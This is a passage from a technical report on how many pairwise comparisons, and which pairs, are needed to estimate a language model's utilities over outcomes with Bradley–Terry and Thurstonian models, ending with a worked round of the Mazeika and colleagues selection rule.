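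Twenty responses to an even pair have a weight of 5. The variance is 0.057/5 = 0.0114, which gives a standard error of 0.107 and a 95 per cent interval of about ±0.21. For two close outcomes, this interval corresponds to about ±5 percentage points in the probability of choosing one over the other. If the model chose the likelier outcome 90 per cent of the time in every pair, the weight would be 1.8 and the standard error would rise to 0.18.

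The calculation assumes that Bradley–Terry is the right model and that no penalty affects the fit. It also assumes independent responses, which are easy to get from a language model because each one can start from a fresh prompt. Asking in both orders makes the formula overestimate the error somewhat, because a model that always answers A splits its responses evenly between the two outcomes every time, with no sampling noise.

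Assuming equal degrees is another simplification. If every pair has the same chance of selection, most outcomes have between 24 and 48 partners. The gap between two outcomes with 24 partners each would have a standard error of 0.13 instead of 0.107. Unplanned comparisons are spread much less evenly. In a network of men's professional tennis matches that Han and colleagues analysed, players had between 21 and 1,503 matches, and the standard errors of the gaps between players ranged from 0.10 to 0.64.

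The most important assumption for active selection is that researchers choose the pairs without looking at the responses. *Adaptive pairwise preference elicitation for decision support* (2026) uses the same covariance formula for numerical answers with normal noise, and notes that the distribution of the estimates changes when earlier answers determine which pairs come next. The resistance still measures the information in the final graph, but an interval calculated from it may no longer cover the true value 95 per cent of the time.

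The intervals work well in simulations when the graph is fixed in advance. Han and colleagues simulated random graphs of 2,048 to 16,384 items with at most one response per pair, and their 95 per cent intervals covered the true gap about 95 per cent of the time. They calculated the weights from the fitted utilities, as a real study would have to. For 500 outcomes, inverting one 500 × 500 matrix gives the standard errors of all 124,750 gaps.

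The intervals failed when a few items received far more comparisons than the rest. Han and colleagues compared 20 of 8,192 items with up to 80 per cent of the others. The average error among those 20 fell from 0.34 to 0.039, but the intervals shrank too far and often missed the true values. Maximum likelihood slightly exaggerates the gaps between items, and this bias doesn't shrink as fast as the standard error. Their clearest example has N outcomes, two of which are each compared L times with every other outcome but never with each other. One of the two has a utility ln 4 above the other, and the rest lie halfway between them. The standard error of the gap is about 3/√[(N − 2)L], while the bias is about 3/(4L) regardless of N. With 500 outcomes and 20 responses per compared pair, the standard error is 0.030 and the bias is 0.038.

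### Bottlenecks

A bottleneck occurs where only a few pairs join two large groups of outcomes. The resistance between outcomes on opposite sides is at least 1 divided by the total weight of the crossing pairs, even if the comparisons within each group are perfect. In the two clusters joined by one pair, the variance between clusters is about 1.11 at weight 1, almost twenty times the variance within a cluster. Five crossing pairs reduce it to 0.27, and twenty reduce it to 0.11. A random graph with 9,000 pairs would have about 4,500 crossing pairs, so bottlenecks arise mainly when researchers compare outcomes within categories.

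Lopsided choices can create a bottleneck even if there are thousands of crossing pairs. Suppose half the outcomes are pleasant, half are catastrophic, and the two groups are 12 utility units apart with nothing in between. In the random graph, the 4,500 crossing pairs receive about 90,000 responses, but their total weight is only 0.55. For such lopsided pairs, the weight is nearly equal to the expected number of upsets (responses that favour the worse outcome). There is a 57 per cent chance of no upsets, in which case the fitted gap between the groups would be infinite.

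Adding outcomes between the groups takes far fewer responses than asking about the existing pairs more often. If we place five outcomes between the groups at intervals of 2 units and ask about each of the six steps 200 times, the model chooses the better outcome 88 per cent of the time at each step, so each step has a weight of 21. The whole chain has a variance of 6/21 = 0.29 and a standard error of 0.53. These 1,200 responses give a more precise estimate of the distance between the groups than the 90,000 did.

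When the graph has a bottleneck, researchers can collect more responses for the pair that crosses it. Li, Shrotriya and Rinaldo (2021), in *ℓ∞-Bounds of the MLE in the BTL Model under General Comparison Graphs*, analyse a barbell graph, in which a single pair joins two complete clusters. They propose one response for each pair within a cluster and N responses for the joining pair, where N is the number of outcomes. With 500 evenly matched outcomes, the 500 responses to the joining pair add less than 1 per cent to the total, and the estimated utility gap between outcomes in opposite clusters has a standard error of about 0.27. With only one response to the joining pair, the estimated gap would be infinite.

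### Close pairs or distant pairs

Close pairs give the most informative responses, but asking only about close pairs produces a graph with no long links. Suppose the outcomes are in order of utility and researchers compare each one with the k nearest on either side. This is a band graph with bandwidth k and degree 2k. Send one unit of current from one end to the other. Away from the ends, the voltage falls by the same amount, v, from each outcome to the next. A pair s places apart has a voltage difference of sv and therefore carries a current of wsv. Between any two neighbouring outcomes there are s pairs of length s that span the gap. Together they must carry the whole current:

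wv(1² + 2² + … + k²) = 1

Over N outcomes the total voltage difference, and so the end-to-end resistance, is about

N / [w(1² + 2² + … + k²)]

Doubling the bandwidth reduces this resistance almost eightfold. For 500 outcomes and k = 18, the sum of squares is 2,109, and the formula gives a resistance of 0.24 between the two end outcomes at weight 1. These outcomes have only 18 partners each, which adds about 0.11. The total of 0.35 is six times the resistance in a random graph of the same degree. For two outcomes picked at random, the band's resistance averages about 0.13, a little more than twice the random graph's.

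Chen derives an error bound for band graphs and concludes that the lack of long-range pairs does little harm once k reaches about √N, which is 22 for 500 outcomes and 100 for 10,000. When k is smaller, adding a few long-range pairs helps a great deal. With 500 outcomes and k = 3, the band has 1,494 pairs and an average resistance of about 12. Adding 50 random pairs, 3 per cent more, would reduce the average to about 1 if the new pairs carried full weight.

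However, random pairs rarely carry full weight. If the utilities were evenly spread over 20 Bradley–Terry units, 74 per cent of random pairs would get the same answer in all ten responses, as in Autenrieth's data for GPT-5.1. The average information from a response to a random pair would be 0.047, less than a fifth of that from a response to an even pair.

The next table gives approximate standard errors for four designs under this assumption. In each design, every outcome away from the ends of the list is compared with about 36 others, and researchers collect 20 responses per pair.

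| Partners of each outcome | 500 outcomes | 10,000 outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| 18 nearest on either side | 0.17 | 0.57 |
| 36 at random from the whole list | 0.28 | 0.28 |
| 16 nearest on either side and 4 at random | 0.17 | 0.14 |
| 36 at random from those within 2 utility units | 0.14 | 0.12 |

With 500 outcomes, the tight band has a lower standard error than random pairs because a bandwidth of 18 is close to √N. Switching four of each outcome's partners to random ones makes almost no difference. With 10,000 outcomes, the band's standard error is twice that of random pairs, and the same switch cuts it by three-quarters.

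The last design is the best in both columns, so the most useful partners are close but not the closest. In the band calculation, a pair contributes its squared length times its weight, so each response to a pair with utility gap g contributes g²p(1 − p) to the long-distance links. This peaks at a gap of 2.4, where the model chooses the better outcome 92 per cent of the time (94 per cent under a Thurstonian model with equal variances). Closer pairs are better for placing an outcome among its neighbours, so a good design needs a range of gaps.

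These figures assume that researchers know the utilities before they choose the pairs. In practice, they have only rough estimates, so some of the outcomes they select as nearest will actually be further away. These mistakes can help, because they widen the band.

In *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026) also found evidence for a moderate approach. They trained small neural networks on synthetic comparisons among 16 items and varied how the losing item was drawn, from nearly always weak to nearly always strong. Both extremes gave poorly connected data, and poor connectivity consistently came with low accuracy. But better connectivity didn't improve accuracy when the true gaps between items were small, because even small errors in the fitted scores reversed the order of two items. The experiments used only 16 items, so they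 can't show how the effect grows with the length of the list.

### The spectral gap and worst-case bounds

Much of the theory summarises a graph by its spectral gap, λ₂, also called the algebraic connectivity. This gap is zero when the graph is disconnected and small when there is a bottleneck. Its eigenvector is the pattern of utilities that the responses determine least well. In the two clusters, this pattern raises one cluster and lowers the other, while in a band it stretches or compresses the whole scale.

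| Graph on 500 outcomes, weight 1 | Spectral gap | Highest resistance allowed by the gap (2/λ₂) | Actual highest resistance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random regular, degree 36 | 24 | 0.08 | about 0.06 |
| Band, k = 18 | 0.083 | 24 | 0.35 |
| Two clusters, one pair between them | 0.008 | 250 | about 1.1 |
| Path | 0.00004 | 51,000 | 499 |

The spectral gap is a good warning sign but a poor estimate of the error. The worst pattern of errors has variance 1/λ₂, but this is spread over all 500 outcomes, so the error in the difference between any two is much smaller. Chen makes the same criticism of earlier work based on spectral gaps and argues for using effective resistance instead.

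Shah and colleagues use the spectral gap to bound the minimax error, which is the error of the best possible fitting method under the least favourable utilities. With T responses in total, the squared error summed over the N outcomes is at least a constant times N²/T for any graph. Complete graphs, stars and expanders (sparse graphs without bottlenecks) all achieve this rate. Random regular graphs of degree 3 or more are nearly always expanders. Shah and colleagues recommend a low-degree expander for small budgets, since a complete graph needs at least one response for every pair.

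For the path, the cycle and the barbell, they prove only that the minimax error lies between N³/T and N⁴/T. They conjecture that the exact rate is proportional to the sum of the diagonal entries of L⁺, which would give N³/T for all three graphs. The resistance calculation is consistent with this conjecture, since the path's variance in the earlier table is about 170 (N/3) times that of the complete graph. In their simulations, the path and the barbell also had the largest errors.

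The total error can be small even when one outcome is badly placed, so Li and colleagues bound the largest error of any single outcome. Their lower bound on the square of this error is of order N/T. For well-connected graphs with fairly equal degrees, their upper bound matches it up to a logarithmic factor and a factor that depends on the range of utilities. For a path with L responses per pair, they show the largest error is at most of order √(N log N/L), which is again close to the prediction from resistance. Their general bound is much looser for graphs with bottlenecks. For a barbell, it requires more than N⁵ log N responses, and they acknowledge that the earlier bound by Shah and colleagues requires fewer.

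Han and colleagues bound each gap separately. Their bound has one term that grows with the square root of the pair's resistance and another, of order (log N)²/λ₂, that covers the bias. The example with two central outcomes shows that the second term can't be dropped in general.

None of these bounds is much use for estimating the error in a particular study. The constants in Shah and colleagues' upper bound grow exponentially with the range of utilities and exceed 10¹⁶ when that range is 20 units. The corresponding factor in Li and colleagues' bound depends only on the largest gap among the compared pairs, which favours band graphs, and it is about 4 for the band with k = 18. But the band's spectral gap is so small that the bound is still several hundred utility units, whereas the standard error calculated from the resistance is 0.17.

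## How many comparisons does each outcome need?

The number depends on how the utilities will be used. A dozen partners per outcome will usually connect the graph, but telling apart two outcomes with nearly equal utilities can take thousands of responses. Only some of these requirements grow with the length of the list.

Studies also count comparisons differently. If a study has 500 outcomes and collects 20 responses to each of 9,000 pairs, "comparisons per outcome" could mean 18 (pairs divided by outcomes), 36 (the average number of other outcomes each one is paired with) or 720 (the average number of responses involving each outcome). Below, an outcome's "degree" is the number of other outcomes it is paired with, and its "responses" are the answers to those pairs.

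### A finite fit

With random pairs, a list of 500 outcomes needs about 11 partners per outcome to have a 99 per cent chance of forming a connected graph, and a list of 10,000 needs about 14.

A finite estimate takes roughly twice as many if the model answers each pair only once. Take the easiest case, in which the model has no preferences and every response is a coin toss. An outcome with d partners on average loses to about d/2 of them, so the chance that it loses to none is about e^(−d/2). The chance that it beats none is the same. The expected number of undefeated or winless outcomes is therefore

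2N · e^(−d/2)

For 500 outcomes this falls to 1 at about 14 partners and to 0.01 at 23.

The formula agrees closely with simulations by Han, Ye and colleagues (2020) in *Asymptotic Theory of Sparse Bradley–Terry Model*. They drew random pairs, allowed at most one response to each, and counted how often the Zermelo–Ford condition failed. With 100 equally strong items and 10 partners each, it failed in 70 per cent of runs, compared with 71 per cent under the formula. With 200 items and 14 partners, it failed in 26 per cent of runs, compared with 27 per cent under the formula. With 500 items and 23 partners, both figures are about 1 per cent.

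Real preferences raise the requirement quickly. The table shows how often the simulated fits had no finite solution as the strengths, e^u, spread out.

| Items | Average partners | All equal | Strongest √N times the weakest | Strongest N times the weakest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 14 | 26% | 87% | 99.9% |
| 200 | 33 | 0% | 1% | 26% |
| 500 | 23 | 1% | 56% | 99.8% |
| 500 | 56 | 0% | 0% | 6% |

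For 500 items, the last two columns correspond to utility ranges of 3.1 and 6.2. The lists in preference studies probably span a wider range than either. When a finite fit existed, the 95 per cent intervals contained the true gap about 95 per cent of the time, even with 23 partners. So the main danger of a very sparse random design is that no finite fit exists.

### What the large-sample theorems require

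Statisticians usually ask how fast the number of partners must grow with N for the largest error among all the outcomes to shrink towards zero. *Sparse Paired Comparisons in the Bradley-Terry Model* (Yan, Yang and Xu, 2012) gave an early answer for designs that leave some pairs out. It requires every two outcomes to share a fixed fraction of the list as common partners, so the number of partners must grow in proportion to N and the number of compared pairs in proportion to N². Its motivating example was an American football season, in which 32 teams play 208 of the 496 possible pairings. Preference studies usually compare a smaller share of the possible pairs. If 500 outcomes have 36 random partners each, two outcomes share fewer than three partners on average, and 7 or 8 per cent of all possible pairs share none.

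Han, Ye and colleagues removed the need for common partners by following longer chains of comparisons. They start from the outcome whose strength the fit overestimates most and show that some of its partners must have similar errors, then some of their partners, and so on until the set of outcomes with similar errors contains more than half of all outcomes. A second set, built the same way from the most underestimated outcome, also contains more than half. The two sets must overlap, so the largest and smallest errors can't be far apart. This argument works when the number of partners per outcome grows as (ln N)³ and the range of strengths stays bounded.

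Neither result directly gives a budget. For 500 outcomes, (ln N)³ is 240 partners each. The same paper's condition for normally distributed errors, which justifies confidence intervals, requires the share of pairs compared to be well above (ln N)^(1/5)/N^(1/10). At N = 500 this is 77 per cent, yet in simulations the intervals worked with less than 5 per cent of the pairs. The conditions reflect the limits of the proofs, and later work has relaxed them. Fang and colleagues report proofs that the worst error goes to zero as N grows when the number of partners is of order ln N, and that errors become normal when it is of order some power of ln N. The results on worst error also hold for a class of models that includes the Thurstonian model with equal variances. Fang and colleagues also cite a proof of normal errors that needs only ln N partners but at least (N ln N)² responses per pair, or nearly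 ten million for 500 outcomes.

"Of order ln N" also leaves out a constant that matters in practice. When Han, Ye and colleagues set the average number of partners to exactly ln N (7 to 10 for lists of 1,000 to 15,000 items), none of their runs had a finite fit. Even at 330 partners, the worst of 1,000 estimated strengths was off by 48 per cent on average. The typical error was much smaller, with a standard error of about 0.16 for the gap between two of those items.

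### The right order

Suppose the model is perfectly consistent and the study needs only a ranking. There are N! possible orders, and each answer can at best rule out half of those that remain, so any method needs at least log₂(N!) answers in the worst case. For 500 outcomes this is about 3,770 answers, which cover 3 per cent of the pairs and average about 15 per outcome. Doubling the number of outcomes adds about two answers per outcome.

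Ordinary sorting methods come close to this bound. One method inserts outcomes one at a time into a sorted list, comparing each with the middle of the list, then with the middle of the remaining half, and so on. It takes at most 3,989 answers for 500 outcomes. Quicksort compares every other outcome with one chosen at random, splits the list into those above and those below, and repeats this within each part. It takes about 4,800 answers on average. Maystre and Grossglauser prove in *Just Sort It! A Simple and Effective Approach to Active Preference Learning* that Quicksort also performs well when answers contain Bradley–Terry noise, under certain assumptions about the utilities.

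Choosing pairs at random is impractical for recovering the exact ranking. Only a direct comparison can show which of two neighbours in the ranking is better, so the sample must contain all 499 neighbouring pairs. To have an even chance of including them all, researchers would have to ask about all but about 170 of the 124,750 pairs. A rough ranking takes far fewer comparisons. If each outcome is compared with 36 random partners, the nearest partner on either side is about 13 places away on average.

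Noise also prevents active methods from recovering the exact order. In the earlier example of 500 outcomes spread evenly over 20 Bradley–Terry units, 36 random partners per outcome and 20 responses per pair gave a standard error of 0.28, while neighbouring outcomes are 0.04 apart. Putting 95 per cent of neighbouring pairs in the right order would require a standard error of 0.024, and so about 130 times as many responses, or 24 million. With the original 180,000 responses, the fit would still put about 99 per cent of all pairs in the right order. Almost all of the remaining 1 per cent, some 1,400 pairs, would be outcomes within a couple of dozen places of each other.

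A study can therefore report a very high share of correctly ordered pairs even if its top ten is unreliable. Sorting can give a perfect order, but it doesn't show how far apart the outcomes' utilities are.

### A given standard error

In a well-connected random graph, most of the error in a utility gap comes from the responses in which the two outcomes themselves appear. If each outcome appears in R responses, and each response carries information I on average, the gap's standard error s satisfies

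s² ≈ 2/(R·I), so R ≈ 2/(I·s²)

Because N does not appear in this formula, a list of 10,000 outcomes needs the same number of responses per outcome as a list of 500, once the graph is well connected. The total number of responses therefore grows in proportion to N.

For evenly matched pairs under Bradley–Terry, I is 0.25, so R is 8/s². A standard error of 0.5 requires 32 responses per outcome, 0.2 requires 200 and 0.1 requires 800. Halving the standard error requires four times as many responses. If the model instead chooses the preferred outcome 90 per cent of the time in every pair, all these response counts nearly triple.

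The size of the gap between two utilities determines which of these a study needs. If a model would choose one outcome over another 60 per cent of the time, their utilities differ by 0.41, and showing that this gap isn't zero requires a standard error of about 0.2. For a 90 per cent preference, the gap is 2.2 and the formula gives about seven responses, which is too few for a dependable fit. For gaps that large, the minimum is the number of responses needed to get a finite estimate.

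### A given correlation

Many studies summarise precision by repeating the whole measurement and correlating the two sets of utilities. Let S be the standard deviation of the true utilities across the list. The error variance of one utility is about 1/(R·I), half that of a gap. If the errors in the two runs are independent, the expected correlation is

ρ = S² / [S² + 1/(R·I)]

Psychologists call this quantity reliability. The correlation between one run and the utilities that unlimited data on every pair would give is higher, at √ρ, because only one of the two sets contains noise. Rearranging the formula gives the responses needed per outcome:

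R = [ρ/(1 − ρ)] / (I·S²)

The next table applies this to random pairs and normally distributed utilities, measured in Bradley–Terry units.

| Correlation between reruns | Correlation with full-data utilities | Responses per outcome, S = 0.5 | S = 1 | S = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 0.84 | 41 | 12 | 3 |
| 0.90 | 0.95 | 160 | 48 | 11 |
| 0.94 | 0.97 | 270 | 84 | 20 |
| 0.98 | 0.99 | 860 | 260 | 62 |

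The smallest numbers are too low, because a fit with so few responses is rarely finite without a penalty. More importantly, the columns show that a widely spread list needs far fewer responses to reach the same correlation, even though each lopsided pair is less informative. Researchers could therefore raise the correlation by adding catastrophes and windfalls to the list, without learning any more about the outcomes in between. A correlation is hard to interpret without the spread of the utilities, or at least the standard error of a typical gap.

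The best practical evidence on how reliability depends on the number of comparisons comes from schools. In comparative judgement, assessors say which of two pieces of student work is better, and a Bradley–Terry type of model turns their decisions into scores. *A meta-analysis on the reliability of comparative judgement* (Verhavert, Bouwer and colleagues, 2019) pooled 49 such assessments. Reaching a reliability of 0.70 took 10 to 14 comparisons per piece of work, and reaching 0.90 took 26 to 37.

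The lower figure matches the column for S = 1, which suggests that student work is spread over a fairly narrow range. Under the formula, raising reliability from 0.70 to 0.90 in a single assessment should take nearly four times as many comparisons, but the midpoints of the two ranges differ by a factor of only 2.6. Pooling could explain some of this gap, because assessments differ in how varied the work is and how well the assessors agree. The reliability figures may also be too high, because they are calculated from the fitted scores and their standard errors rather than by running each assessment twice, and adaptive selection can inflate that estimate.

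These numbers should be applied to language models with care. An assessment usually collects one decision per pair, so 30 comparisons mean 30 responses spread over up to 30 different partners, which is not equivalent to 30 responses on a single pair. With 10 to 14 comparisons per item, Han, Ye and colleagues often found no finite fit, even when the items were equally strong, so scores in that range will often depend on a penalty or some other correction. A reliability of 0.90 may be enough to grade essays but not to support a claim about two particular outcomes, because the error in the estimated gap between them is still almost half as large as the standard deviation of the true utilities.

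### New pairs or repeated responses

The calculations so far treat all responses alike, whether they come from one pair or many, which is right if the choice model is exactly true. In practice, some pairs will deviate from it. For example, a model might favour one outcome over another more strongly than their utilities imply, perhaps because the two descriptions share a word or because one makes the other look worse. Such a deviation recurs each time the same pair is asked about, but differs from one pair to the next.

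Suppose the log-odds for each pair equal the utility gap plus a quirk of that pair, and the quirks are independent with standard deviation τ. Let K be the number of responses per pair and d the number of partners. Observed log-odds also contain sampling noise with variance σ²/K, where σ² is 1/[p(1 − p)], or 4 for an even pair. The error variance of a fitted utility is then about

(τ² + σ²/K) / d

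Increasing K shrinks only the second term, so once K is well above σ²/τ², more repeats make almost no difference. With τ = 0.5, this threshold is 16 responses. A quirk of size 0.5 turns an even choice into a split of about 62 to 38.

If we fix the number of responses per outcome at R = dK, the variance becomes (Kτ² + σ²)/R, which rises with every repeat. Under this formula, the best design always asks about as many pairs as possible and repeats none. The table shows the standard error of a gap for 500 outcomes and 180,000 responses, assuming that the utilities are close together.

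| Responses per pair | Partners | No quirks | τ = 0.5 | τ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 240 | 3 | 0.15 | 0.60 | 1.16 |
| 60 | 12 | 0.11 | 0.24 | 0.44 |
| 20 | 36 | 0.11 | 0.16 | 0.26 |
| 10 | 72 | 0.11 | 0.14 | 0.20 |
| 5 | 144 | 0.11 | 0.12 | 0.16 |
| 2 | 360 | 0.11 | 0.11 | 0.13 |

Above a dozen partners, the split between partners and repeats hardly matters if the model fits perfectly, so spreading the responses over more pairs is a low-risk way to guard against misfit. Suppose τ is 0.5 and a study with 36 partners and 20 responses per pair can double its total number of responses. Collecting 40 responses per pair would reduce the standard error from 0.16 to 0.14, while using 72 partners would reduce it to 0.11. With 36 partners, even unlimited repeats could not bring it below 0.12.

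There are still reasons to ask about the same pair more than once. Position bias makes two responses, one in each order, a sensible minimum. Researchers also need repeats to measure how consistent the model is, and to tell a quirk from chance or an even split from a firm preference that the utilities fail to predict. Repeats can take little extra compute, because most of the compute for a one-letter answer goes into processing the question, and some software can do that once and then draw many answers. If the software reports the model's probabilities for A and B directly, one call in each order removes nearly all the sampling noise, leaving only quirks to average out. The best use of the remaining budget is then to compare each outcome with more partners.

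A study that repeats its questions can estimate τ from its own data. With 20 responses to an evenly matched pair, the observed share varies around the prediction by chance with a standard deviation of 11 percentage points. If τ is 0.5, the standard deviation rises to about 17 points. Repeating a few hundred random pairs would be enough to detect this difference, and the other pairs could get two responses each. Chawla and colleagues found more violations of a single-scale rule than sampling noise could explain, so τ is unlikely to be zero in models of the size they tested. But they did not express the violations as a standard deviation, so their result doesn't show how many pairs a fixed number of responses should be spread across.

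### What studies have used

In the largest language-model study of this kind, relatively few comparisons per task produced a repeatable scale. Gilg (2026), in *Models have linear representations of what tasks they like*, measured the preferences of Gemma-3-27B, a Google model, over 10,000 tasks, including ordinary user requests, competition mathematics and harmful requests. The model saw two tasks at a time and had to choose one and complete it. Gilg selected pairs with the rule that Mazeika and colleagues designed, using "~15 comparisons per task", and fitted a Thurstonian model. Three reruns with different random seeds produced utilities that correlated at 0.94 with the original ones.

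The figure of 15 is most likely the number of pairs divided by the number of tasks. An early version of the follow-up paper gives 150,000 pairs for the 10,000 tasks, and each pair includes two tasks, so each task had about 30 partners on average. A similar study with 15 partners per task would collect only 75,000 pairs, half as many, and by the reliability formula its reruns should correlate at about 0.89. The 150,000 pairs are 0.3 per cent of all possible pairs.

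A rerun correlation of 0.94 implies that each run's utilities would correlate at about 0.97 with the average of many such runs. If the utilities were normally distributed, one run would order about 8 per cent of all pairs of tasks differently from that average, and two runs would order about 11 per cent differently from each other. Much of the agreement probably comes from large differences between topics, because the model strongly preferred mathematics and fiction and strongly avoided harmful requests. The correlation therefore doesn't show that the study could rank two mathematics problems. Errors shared by all the runs, such as those caused by the question's wording or the selection rule, also wouldn't lower the correlation.

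This precision was enough for Gilg's purpose, which was to predict the utilities from the model's internal activations. Noise in the utilities limits any such predictor to a correlation of about 0.97, and Gilg's reached 0.86, so more precise utilities would have raised it only slightly. The limit was tighter for predicting individual choices, at about 87 per cent accuracy according to a footnote in Gilg's post, because the utilities themselves don't fit all of the choices.

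In the later version of the work, *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026) used 6,000 tasks and added a test relevant to quirks. For about 4,000 of the tasks, they removed one of the five sources at a time, along with every comparison involving its tasks, and refitted the utilities. When they removed the harmful requests, which made up a tenth of the tasks, the remaining utilities correlated at 0.990 with the original fit. Removing any one of the three largest sources, each a quarter of the tasks, gave correlations between 0.931 and 0.945.

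Those last figures are lower than the loss of data alone would explain. The two fits share most of their responses, and so most of their noise. If the utilities were as repeatable as in the earlier reruns, dropping a random quarter of the comparisons should leave a correlation of about 0.99. One explanation is that a task's utility depends partly on the kind of task it is compared with, an effect that would be shared by a whole category. Another is that the removed tasks connected different parts of the scale. The lowest correlation came from removing a set of general instructions, which may lie between the mathematics problems and the harmful requests and so link the two. Active selection could add to either effect by matching some tasks mostly with partners from the source that was later removed. In each case, it matters which partners an outcome has as well as how many.

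*When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) used shorter lists and more data per outcome. Each fit covered 136 to 168 outcomes and used between 3,542 and 13,572 responses, with a median of about 9,100. At the median, each outcome appeared in roughly 120 responses. Every pair appeared in both orders, so an outcome had at most about 60 partners. The researchers required each fit to predict at least 85 per cent of held-out pairs correctly, and all 28 did. This test is fairly easy when utilities range widely, because even a rough scale gets most pairs right. They used it only as a sanity check before choosing outcomes with high and low utilities, and a rough scale is enough for that.

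The table puts these designs beside those from earlier sections.

| Data | Outcomes | Partners per outcome | Responses per outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autenrieth, GPT-5.1 | 144 | 143 | 1,430 |
| Mazeika and colleagues | 500 | about 36 | about 720 |
| *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, median fit | 136–168 | at most about 60 | about 120 |
| Human joke ratings used by Chawla and colleagues | 4,030 | 14 | about 70 |
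| Gilg, Gemma-3-27B | 10,000 | about 30 | at least 30 |

Among the sparse designs, the number of partners per outcome varies much less than the number of responses. Mazeika and colleagues collected six times as many responses per outcome as the median fit in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, but compared each outcome with fewer partners. Their standard errors should be about 2.4 times smaller for a similar list of outcomes if pairs have no quirks. If τ is 0.5 and the other study asked about each pair only twice, that factor falls to about 1.7, and with τ = 1 it falls to about 1.2.

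## How does the selection rule used for language models work?

Mazeika and colleagues designed a rule that chooses pairs in batches, and several later studies have reused or adapted it. The rule favors pairs of outcomes that have similar fitted utilities and have been compared with few others so far. It uses only the fitted means and a count of comparisons, so it takes little compute but doesn't account for some things that affect the error.

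### The steps and their defaults

The procedure runs as follows.

1. Draw a random graph in which every outcome has d partners, ask about its pairs and fit a Thurstonian model.
2. Give every unasked pair two scores: the gap between its fitted means, |μ(x) − μ(y)|, and the sum of its two outcomes' degrees.
3. Keep the pairs that are both in the lowest P per cent of gaps and in the lowest Q per cent of degree sums.
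4. If too few pairs remain, raise P and Q by a factor α and filter again.
5. Draw a batch of κ pairs at random from those that remain. If there are still fewer than κ, fill the batch with random unasked pairs.
6. Ask about the batch, refit the model to all the responses and go back to step 2, for T rounds in total.

The version of the paper published at NeurIPS, a machine-learning conference, gives these defaults:

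| Setting | Default | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Partners at the start, d | 2 | N pairs before any selection |
| Gap filter, P | 10 | Keeps the tenth of unasked pairs with the smallest gaps |
| Degree filter, Q | 20 | Keeps the fifth with the fewest earlier comparisons |
| Batch size, κ | 500 | Pairs asked between one fit and the next |
| Relaxation factor, α | 1.5 | Raises P from 10 to 15 and Q from 20 to 30, and so on |
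| Rounds, T | 2N log₂ N / κ, rounded down | 17 rounds for 500 outcomes |
| Responses per pair | 20 | Ten in each order |

The gap filter favours pairs for which the fit predicts a nearly even choice, because those comparisons carry the most information. The degree filter stops a few outcomes from taking up most of the comparisons. The random draw in step 5 allows some comparisons between outcomes further apart in utility, which a rule that always took the closest pairs would leave out.

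### The budget

For 500 outcomes, 2N log₂ N gives the 8,965 pairs that Mazeika and colleagues report. At 20 responses per pair, that makes their 179,300 responses. The number of pairs is about 2.4 times the minimum needed to sort 500 outcomes with a perfectly consistent model. It is also about nine times the number of fitted parameters, which is 1,000 because each outcome has a mean and a variance.

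The loop as published doesn't produce exactly 8,965 pairs. The start uses 500 pairs and the 17 rounds add 8,500, which makes 9,000. One possible explanation is that the last batch was cut to 465 pairs to stay within the budget. The difference of 35 pairs, or 700 responses, makes no practical difference at this size. For other lists, the rounding matters more:

| Outcomes | 2N log₂ N | Rounds | Pairs the loop asks about | Share of all pairs | Average degree |
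|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 45 | 494 | 0 | 45 | 4.5% | 2 |
| 100 | 1,328 | 2 | 1,100 | 22% | 22 |
| 500 | 8,965 | 17 | 9,000 | 7.2% | 36 |
| 1,000 | 19,931 | 39 | 20,500 | 4.1% | 41 |
| 10,000 | 265,754 | 531 | 275,500 | 0.6% | 55 |

With 45 outcomes or fewer and the default batch size, the formula gives zero rounds. A study would then fit its utilities only to the random starting comparisons, which pair each outcome with two others. Studies with short lists can avoid this by using a smaller batch size or asking about every pair.

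### One round by hand

Take eight outcomes, which form 28 pairs. Suppose the random start happens to be a single cycle, and the model gives these made-up responses:

| Pair | Responses for the first outcome |
|---|---|
| $5,000 over three hours of legal translation | 18 of 20 |
| A child is cured over $5,000 | 16 of 20 |
| A child is cured over a new particle is discovered | 15 of 20 |
| New particle over a bicycle | 15 of 20 |
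| A parrot over a bicycle | 12 of 20 |
| Parrot over a coffee mug | 15 of 20 |
| A concert ticket over a coffee mug | 12 of 20 |
| Concert ticket over legal translation | 15 of 20 |

The example uses a Bradley–Terry fit, which doesn't change the selection steps. The responses fit a single scale exactly, so each utility can be found by adding log-odds along the cycle. With legal translation set to zero, the concert ticket is at ln 3 = 1.10, the mug is ln 1.5 = 0.41 lower at 0.69, and so on up to the child at 3.58.

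Twenty pairs remain unasked. Every outcome has two partners, so every degree sum is 4 and the degree filter can't tell the pairs apart. The smallest gaps are:

| Unasked pair | Gap |
|---|---|
| New particle and $5,000 | 0.29 |
| Bicycle and concert ticket | 0.29 |
| $5,000 and parrot | 0.41 |
| New particle and parrot | 0.69 |
| Parrot and concert ticket | 0.69 |
| Bicycle and mug | 0.69 |
| Mug and legal translation | 0.69 |

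Because this list is short, suppose the batch is four pairs. At P = 10, only the first two pairs pass, which is too few. Raising P to 15 adds a third. Raising it to 22.5 puts the cutoff among the four pairs tied at 0.69, so seven pairs pass if ties count. Suppose the random draw picks particle–$5,000, $5,000–parrot, particle–parrot and bicycle–ticket.

The model then picks the particle over the $5,000 in 8 of 20 responses, where the fit predicted about 11. The other three results are close to their predictions: $5,000 over the parrot in 12, the particle over the parrot in 13 and the bicycle over the ticket in 11. Refitting to all 12 pairs gives:

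| Outcome | Utility before | Utility after | Degree before | Degree after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Child cured | 3.58 | 3.49 | 2 | 2 |
| New particle | 2.48 | 2.22 | 2 | 4 |
| $5,000 | 2.20 | 2.29 | 2 | 4 |
| Parrot | 1.79 | 1.71 | 2 | 4 |
| Bicycle | 1.39 | 1.24 | 2 | 3 |
| Concert ticket | 1.10 | 1.05 | 2 | 3 |
| Coffee mug | 0.69 | 0.63 | 2 | 2 |
| Legal translation | 0 | 0 | 2 | 2 |

The $5,000 now ranks above the particle. The child's utility has also changed, although nobody asked about it again, because the fit places it relative to the other two.

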